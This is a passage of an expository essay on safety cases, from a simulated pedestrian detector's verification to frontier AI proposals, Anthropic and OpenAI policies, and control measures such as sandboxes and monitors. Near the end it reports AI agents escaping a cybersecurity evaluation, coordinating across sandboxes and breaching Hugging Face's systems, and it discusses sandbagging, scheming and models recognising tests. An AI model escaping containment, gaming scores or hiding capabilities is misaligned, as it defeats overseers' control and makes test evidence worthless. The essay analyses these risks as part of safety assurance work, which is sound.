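The average miss rate across the three pedestrian figures was well below the 7 per cent limit because SMIRK hardly ever missed the businesswoman and missed the child in less than 1 per cent of images. The team analysed children separately, describing them as the "most troublesome slice" of the data. This was true at long range, where a child fills very few pixels, but within 50 metres the worker was a much greater problem.

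Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK also treats it as unfamiliar from then on, whatever later images show. SMIRK did brake for the worker in all four of the main test scenarios that included him, but four successes can't rule out a serious weakness. Even if the team had chosen its scenarios at random, 50 successes out of 50, counting the repeats, would show only that the failure rate was below about 6 per cent, by the rule of thumb from the clifftop example.

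SMIRK also did worse than its average on people at the edge of the picture. With the check on, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22 per cent. Someone who steps into the road just ahead of a car may first appear at the edge of its camera image. The next image may show more of the person, but waiting for it delays detection.

The safety case was still of some use despite these errors. Borg and colleagues published their counts by type of pedestrian, as AMLAS encourages, which lets outsiders find the errors. Someone who read only the overall results would have learned only that the system passed.

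### From the simulator to a road

In the simulator, the detector recognised human figures that were not in its training data, including the child, and the complete system rejected every simple shape. This evidence supports a modest claim about how the system performs in the simulator, but much less of it would apply to a real road.

The verification data contain 208,884 images, but these came from only 1,848 runs with pedestrians and 40 with shapes. Images from the same run are very similar, so they aren't independent tests. The images also show only three human figures, one of which SMIRK handled badly, so there is a sample of only three for judging how it handles a new kind of pedestrian.

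It is hard to cover all the conditions of use even when developers know what varies. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. If engineers also considered ten degrees of dirt on the camera, there would be 168,560. SMIRK's 25 scenarios with pedestrians came from 2,430 possible combinations. The team chose them so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once, which is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two conditions. A fault that needs three may not show up.

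The simulator contains only what someone has put there, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their examples of non-pedestrians very limited. A real road has dogs, bins, signposts and shadows. The team also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and says that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

The false detection rate is also hard to transfer to real driving. Fewer than 4 per cent of the images within 80 metres had no pedestrian, whereas a driver on a country road sees no pedestrians most of the time. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a false detection every 100 seconds if the detector ran continuously. But it runs only when the radar reports a likely collision, so the frequency of ghost braking would depend heavily on how often a real radar reported one.

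The check for unfamiliar inputs can't fill these gaps. It runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can stop SMIRK from braking but can't detect someone the detector has missed. Its neural network compresses a patch of the image and then rebuilds it, which should work badly for unfamiliar things. At close range the check could not reliably tell cylinders from people, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. An earlier version processed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out shapes such as the cylinders. The final version processes only the area around the detected object, so it may not detect that the car has left its operating limits.

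### Redundancy, narrow limits and monitoring

Hawkins and colleagues allow weaker requirements for a learned component if other parts of the system provide a backup. Whether they do depends on how engineers combine the parts. Suppose a radar misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a camera system misses 2 per cent, independently. SMIRK brakes only if both detect the pedestrian, so it would miss about 3 per cent. A car that braked when either sensor detected a pedestrian would miss only 0.02 per cent, but it would also brake for both sensors' false alarms. SMIRK's design therefore gives some protection against ghost braking, but its only backup for a missed pedestrian is the driver. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on automation, as Uber's test driver apparently did.

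Combining several images can also make up for errors in one, but it helps less when errors tend to occur together, as SMIRK's do. If a detector is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images is right 94 per cent of the time. With the check on, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in about 2 per cent of images where one is within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more. In fact 2.3 per cent did, about six times as many, because whatever makes the system miss a person in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

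Narrow operating limits are a stronger reply, because they reduce what the developer has to prove. Burton and McDermid consider machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined setting, and say that anything broader raises many open questions. But a limit helps only if the car or its driver can keep to it. A car can use a light sensor to detect that it is getting dark and hand control back to the driver, but no sensor can guarantee that a country road will have at most one pedestrian and no other cars. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, which would have been well outside SMIRK's limits, but documenting those limits would not by itself have kept a car off that road.

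Monitoring in service might find failures that the tests missed. AMLAS requires developers to monitor inputs, outputs and the assumptions behind the safety case. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that records when a system breaks its safety rules, so that engineers can improve the model. Ghost braking would be easy to record because the driver would feel it. A missed pedestrian may leave no trace unless there is a collision, because the system has no detection to record. The developer could look for occasions when the driver braked hard and the system did not, but this works only while a person is driving.

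### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in the car industry, appeared in 2024. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers the learned models and the system that contains them, and developers use it together with ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its process, which starts with a safety argument and safety requirements, then moves to data and model development. ISO/PAS 8800 thus prescribes the stages of the work and calls for a safety argument, much as AMLAS does.

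*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. The paper says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. SMIRK has a similar gap, since nothing connects its 93 per cent to a number of injuries. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

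Aviation has moved cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning. That guidance covered only systems that assist a human. The agency sets objectives for areas such as data and training, and the applicant has to show how it meets them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aircraft industry, have also worked on a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Like DO-178C, it is a process standard, which covers how developers should work more than what they should build.

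Maibaum and colleagues would probably want more than this. The Canadian concrete code, which they use as their model, sets a minimum strength that an inspector can test for. The developer of a pedestrian detector, however, still has to propose a minimum detection rate and persuade an assessor that it is high enough.

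## Frontier AI: the proposal and its critics

SMIRK had one task on one kind of road, and its developers still couldn't test every condition it might encounter. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Millions of people may use the same model to write software, study chemistry or plan a holiday, and its developer can't examine each use beforehand. In 2024, when governments had few detailed rules for these models, two groups of researchers proposed that developers make safety cases for them.

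In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues complained that others had asked AI companies for evidence of safety without explaining what would count. A proposed California law, for instance, called for a "positive safety determination". Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to argue that a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, was unlikely enough during a fixed period of use.

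The developer would first describe the whole system it planned to use, including the models, other software and staff, and list the outcomes it had to prevent. It would then justify its assumptions about where the system would operate, for example that nobody could steal the models' weights (the numbers they learned in training). Finally, it would look for ways that parts of the system could cause any of those outcomes, alone or together.

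Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, which they explained by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | He is in jail | Safeguards prevent it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | He does not steal | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended |
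| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser says the model is safe |

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. They also rated 16 examples for how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the main evidence of inability, did well on the first two but poorly on the last, because a model that could do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

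### Keeping up with a changing technology

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the earlier arguments about outdated rules and developers' expertise to AI. It adds that only a handful of companies make frontier models, and that they have the resources for the extra work. Buhl and colleagues call safety cases a "future-proof tool" because a safety case doesn't prescribe any particular test or safeguard, so a developer can change its methods as its models change.

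Each case would state the conditions under which it holds. In the proposal's example, the developer allows for some further training and for a year's expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. The developer might also have to update the case if someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

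The safety case format can survive any change in the technology because it can hold any argument, but developers also need good arguments to put in it. Buhl and colleagues conceded that "research breakthroughs will likely be needed" to make convincing ones for more capable systems. They thought developers could already argue reasonably well that a model was unable to cause serious harm. But they expected models to eventually become too capable for that argument, and researchers had no well-established way to support the other kinds. They also advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust.

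In their view, the missing research is a reason to delay the models rather than the safety cases. A developer that can't show that a powerful model is safe enough shouldn't deploy it. The NRC was able to apply the same principle to Oklo because Oklo needed its permission, but a company that judges its own safety case can accept a weak argument.

The two groups also illustrate how little agreement there is on an acceptance criterion. As an example, Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during the period of use. Buhl and colleagues use one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the period of use is a year, the first figure is 10,000 times as permissive as the second. It would also allow a considerable risk to build up. If companies deployed 20 models a year, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the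 chance of at least one catastrophe from ten years of deployments would be

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent.

No one could confirm the stricter figure by experience, because the rule of thumb from the clifftop example would require 30 million years of use without such an event.

### An inability argument about cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what an inability argument could look like. Some of them worked for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The group chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the risks fairly well, and inability because it was the simplest argument and the one developers mostly relied on.

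The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues didn't put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. They divide attacks into conventional and novel. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technically minded person without security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

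To avoid testing every combination, the developer looks for the easiest attacks that could do serious harm. It argues that a model too weak to help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

A developer can't safely test a model on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that need similar skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player must find a hidden string of text in a practice system. These are easy to mark because the player either finds the text or doesn't. The developer uses experiments or expert estimates to establish how well people with different levels of skill do without the AI. It then tries to show that the AI can't raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

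| Step | What the developer claims | Why the claim might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to do serious harm | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| Choosing proxy tasks | A model that fails the puzzles would be little help in a real attack | The developer may prefer puzzles that its model does badly on |
| Setting the pass mark | The scores distinguish non-experts from apprentices | Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers |
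| Testing | The testers got the best performance the model can give | Attackers may have better tools or training data |

A model may score low because it can't do the task or because the testers used it badly. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to try many prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Fine-tuning also provides some protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

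Small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the argument depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, her confidence that all ten are true should be only

0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent.

If one of the claims were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false and leave probabilities for further research.

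The argument about novel attacks is much weaker because it relies on a response plan rather than evidence of inability. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for new ones, revise its case and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm could come before anyone noticed, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw other people's copies.

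The template also focuses on how much a model improves one person's skill. An experienced attacker might learn nothing from a model but use it to attack a hundred targets instead of one. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem for later work, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they considered speculative at the time.

### The premise in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High for cybersecurity. This classification doesn't show that the model could do serious harm.

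The High level also doesn't directly test the template's main example, since a model could be good at cyberattacks without helping a beginner much. But a developer that treats its own model as potentially dangerous can't argue only that the model is unable to cause serious harm. It also has to make a control argument, showing that filters, monitoring and limits on access will prevent that harm.

About fifteen months after the template appeared, OpenAI could no longer take the template's central premise for granted. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues had both expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, so this doesn't refute the argument for safety cases. Inability may still be a good argument for weaker models or other kinds of harm, but where developers can no longer use it, they need the kinds of argument that had no well-established methods in 2024.

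### Is it really a safety case?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. All three work at the University of York, and Habli had earlier called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They point out that AI researchers recommend safety cases because industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. If AI safety cases leave out what those industries do, the industries' experience no longer supports using them.

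In those industries, engineers base a safety case on a hazard analysis, start it during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to take a finished model, test it for a few catastrophic capabilities and call it safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

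The critics also object to defining hazards by the size of the catastrophe they could cause. A badly specified goal is a recognised hazard in AI, and they ask whether it counts only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A developer who ignored it until then would miss the minor failures that give engineers early warning.

The charge that AI researchers omit all this is slightly overstated. Clymer and colleagues based their steps on failure modes and effects analysis, one of the methods the NRC suggested to Oklo. Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer could build its case during training, and Goemans and colleagues suggest using hazard analysis to justify the list of risks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but say it lacks detail.

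The proposal's own example is also only a sketch. It covers two hazards: models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. For each, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. On weapons, for instance, the developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse requests and adds further safeguards. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

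That decision can be hard when people use a model constantly. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a model did a million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 cases. Most might be harmless, but the person accepting the risk would need evidence of that.

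Feakins and colleagues also observe that the harm from human extinction seems infinite, so any chance of it looks unacceptable. They think ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP compares a precaution's cost with the harm it averts, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. Even with finite numbers, the test is very demanding. If a precaution reduced the chance of killing eight billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average and so justify a great deal of expense, but nobody can measure a change that small.

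### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that having to explain why a model is safe will make researchers worse at judging whether it is. Leveson's objection about confirmation bias is similar, but Greenblatt thinks the problem is worse for AI companies because they would very likely carry on even if they couldn't make a good case, and they would want the case to make them look good.

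Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. A report would collect the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' opinions and questions the company can't answer. It wouldn't need a conclusion about how large the risk was. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check the report and anything the company had removed from the public version.

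Greenblatt raises an important counterargument to his own position. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, a report may find no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission for the company to continue. With a safety case, the lack of evidence counts against the company. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that anyone will take strong action merely because a case is bad.

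One reader of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* added that companies would probably write safety cases only for new releases, while they could publish risk reports at other times. That would help when a company uses a model internally for months before selling it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also collects evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has found a fault in how AI researchers use safety cases. Their reply answers his point about evidence better than his point about motives. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that had long used these methods, and its writers still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

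A company can produce both a safety case and a risk report. Greenblatt would let it put a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against the model, so that the assessor hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case was originally a replacement for the safety case, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected it. But a risk case can still be useful alongside a safety case, especially if a regulator pays people to look for what the developer missed.

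Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) doubt that one convincing argument gives a regulator enough information. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, they say they want test results from before and after a company adds its safeguards. If a model is too weak to help make a weapon, an inability argument may be enough to justify its release. But a company that relies on that argument won't learn whether its safeguards could restrain a more capable model. Once it builds a dangerous one, it will need that evidence and may have collected very little. If it tests a model only with safeguards, it won't know how much harm people could do by getting around them. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had disclosed, they found that few tested their models both with and without safeguards.

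According to Feakins and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues also claim that under a British defence standard from 1997, evaluators need only confirm "a single compelling safety case" and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because the Ministry of Defence expects people to keep reviewing equipment until they retire it. Their reply defends safety cases as engineers should use them, but it does not affect the main recommendation. A safety case covering a model's whole life could include both sets of tests.

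### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

The European regulator Leveson describes accepted calculations from applicants because his staff could no longer understand the designs in detail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now companies are under pressure to release models quickly, and an AI can produce a safety case that seems coherent even if nobody has thought it through.

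Under a proposal from August 2026, whoever approves a model would make a small safety case about her own understanding. It would cover the system and its setting, the argument for its safety, the decision she has to make, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. She would have to show that she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise on each of these four subjects, which makes 20 combinations to test. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

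A supporting document would explain why this understanding is good enough for the decision. Among other things, it would identify simplifications and argue that they are close enough to the truth. Looking for such simplifications might have uncovered Boeing's assumption that a failed cell would leave its neighbours intact.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI to write code for robots that work near people. They report that the exercise led them to change the decision, the design and the safety argument, which suggests the method could be useful. But they haven't yet asked anyone to take the tests they devised, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a model from someone who just talks about it confidently. A company could also treat the statement as more paperwork, or have an AI write it. Live questions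 from an independent assessor would make that harder.

### Should the arguments become rules?

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn safety arguments into "hard standards" where they can, because these are more objective. They cite an aviation standard under which a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability. For AI, they cite a commitment by the AI company Anthropic to take particular measures to protect a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet.

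Clymer and colleagues justify Anthropic's rule by arguing that a model is probably safe if it can't copy itself, or if the company has secured its weights and watches its actions well enough. They want regulators to make the argument behind each standard explicit, which would avoid the trouble Rushby had in working out the purpose of some objectives in DO-178C. It would also help people find mistakes. For example, a model that can't copy itself might still help someone make a weapon, so the argument supports a rule about escape but not the conclusion that the model is safe in general.

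Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into standards. They say standards are rigid, whereas the reason for having a safety case is that it can change with the system. Yet they also regret that frontier AI has nothing like the car industry's standard safety levels, and they recommend research to create some. British drone regulation suggests that moving from arguments to standards can work, since the CAA replaced most individual arguments with a common method while leaving some judgement to assessors. The objection from Feakins and colleagues is more persuasive as a warning against setting a standard too early.

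*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, treats the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree. They ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it, and apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and vulnerability reporting. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles and moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

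Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which developers of the most advanced models would write individual safety cases, and regulators would use them to identify good practices. Regulators could then require these practices for later models with similar capabilities, so a company whose model only matched last year's best wouldn't need an original argument. This answers Maibaum and colleagues' complaint about starting from nothing each time, at least for models behind the frontier.

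But experience with a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because better scaffolding might let it do something it couldn't do when the regulator wrote the rule. Each rule would therefore need conditions and an expiry date, much like the safety cases it replaced.

### What carries over from other technologies

Some of the earlier lessons apply to frontier AI with little change. NASA's team tested its radar at the site where it would be used, and AI developers can test a model with the tools and access its users will have. Waymo started in one city, and a company can give a new model to a small group first. Both approaches require the developer to know roughly how people will use the system.

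That is difficult for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all its uses, whereas the drone operator can map her route and SMIRK's developers could exclude darkness and traffic. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of general release. A robotics company could then make its own case for one use, but it would need information about the underlying model, much as Boeing depended on a subcontractor's knowledge of the battery cells. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases that customers could build on.

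Unlike the reactors, batteries and radar in the earlier cases, an AI model might recognise a test, and Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may change their behaviour to pass. If a model completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of thumb from the clifftop example puts its failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, that figure is worthless as evidence about ordinary use, and a million more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Buhl and colleagues think developers may need evidence about how the model works internally, but they noted in 2024 that even the developers didn't understand this.

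Rapid replacement is a more familiar problem. After a software update, Waymo's cars drive enough miles to measure the new version's injury rate, but not its death rate. AI companies can also collect data quickly on common failures such as jailbreaks, but will probably replace a model before they learn much about its rarest failures. A predecessor's record is also weaker evidence for an AI model than for Waymo's software, because a new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't, while a new release of Waymo's software still does the same job.

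Airlines could ground the 787 after two battery failures, and regulators could accept incomplete evidence about drones because a crash was unlikely to kill many people. Some AI failures are equally limited, and a developer can learn from them and correct its argument. But a developer can't recall weights that others have copied, or undo the release of a biological weapon that its model helped someone make. For such harms, the argument has to be right before deployment, when the developer has the least experience to support it.

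## Frontier AI: what developers and governments have done

Unlike Oklo, developers of frontier AI do not need a regulator's permission in the United States or the European Union, so they mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train and release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to set out their reasons in documents that resemble safety cases, but they still decided for themselves whether those reasons were good enough.

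### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic must describe its tests and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

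A Risk Report therefore has hazards, evidence and an argument, but no fixed acceptance criterion. Anthropic could conclude that a risk is high and still go ahead because it expects the benefits to be greater. But it promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and to make a real effort to investigate the case for risk. Ryan Greenblatt had asked for something similar when he argued for risk reports instead of safety cases.

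Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

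Anthropic had previously committed itself to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It changed this policy because it fears that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The new policy still says that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not, for example, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But this is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

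In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite concedes that people could easily have thought the old version required the company to pause unilaterally, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

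Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. That argument bears on whether to go ahead with a risky model, but it gives no reason to think the model is safe. Similarly, the FAA would not have accepted the 787's battery just because a rival aircraft was about to carry a worse one.

Outside experts have a limited role. Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). A model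 could be dangerous in other ways long before it met either test. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request a review of any report.

Anthropic's reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By the time they receive it, executives have approved it, so criticism could appear more than five weeks after that decision. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block the model's deployment. Anthropic says it would like the review to come earlier.

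### One claim about one model

Anthropic's (2026) announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much such documents can depend on judgement. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, so it did not have to write one.

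The first premise of this inability argument was that tests could show whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. But Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out this ability with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then, Anthropic was relying partly on tests and partly on staff judgement to support the premise.

Another premise was that the testers had got the best performance out of the model. Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for this, and the developer can be wrong. Anthropic had disclosed in 2024 that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The last premise was that a model below the threshold was safe enough to need no affirmative case, a judgement Anthropic had made when it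 wrote the policy.

Anthropic evidently saw the weakness, because it didn't rely on the threshold alone. It published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the old policy. Regular Risk Reports took the place of the affirmative case, which the old policy had required once a model reached a threshold.

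### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal deals with an earlier stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. The model may run programs and use other tools during training, so it can cause harm before anyone decides to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new abilities emerge as models improve. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal doesn't cover a model's release or its use inside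 the company.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what a case would contain. The training team would have to show that:

- its tasks and scoring do not reward cheating, and it tracks whether the model recognises tests;
- sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, keep the model away from outside systems, and nobody can alter the records of what it did;
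- monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

Another staff member would look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to reply. The dissent report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended as a remedy for confirmation bias. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. If someone later found a flaw that undermined the case, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

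If OpenAI followed the proposed procedure, a failed safety case would therefore block the activity it was meant to justify. The veto looks stricter than the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject the advice. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can change the procedure. The proposal would also give auditors enough access to check the case, but no veto.

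In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says carrying out the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems useful because a company that investigates only successful escapes will have fewer warnings to learn from.

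### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI wrote its guidelines after an accident that undermined an assumption behind much AI testing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

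METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

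Developers rely on isolation to test dangerous abilities safely, assuming that a model in a sandbox can't hurt anyone outside it. That assumption failed most visibly in July. They may also treat agents in separate sandboxes as independent trials. If 1,200 independent agents all behaved well, the rule of thumb from the clifftop example would put the rate of bad behaviour below 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25 per cent. But if the agents can exchange messages, one bad idea can reach hundreds of them, and the 1,200 trials may provide little more evidence than one.

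Isolation also protects the test results. An agent that finds out how the scoring works might get a high score without having the skill, or deliberately get a low one to hide a skill it has. Either would weaken an inability argument, because the developer would no longer know what the score measured.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations.

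Engineers build sandboxes because they expect that a program might try to get out, so this hazard was already known. The incident resembles the 787 battery fires, where Boeing also had too little evidence that a known kind of failure would stay contained. The cooperation among hundreds of agents was less familiar and may better illustrate what Leveson feared. Even so, testers could have checked beforehand whether agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could communicate.

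### What OpenAI stopped and changed

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as the reasons. The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

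Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under the new requirements, OpenAI tightened network restrictions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

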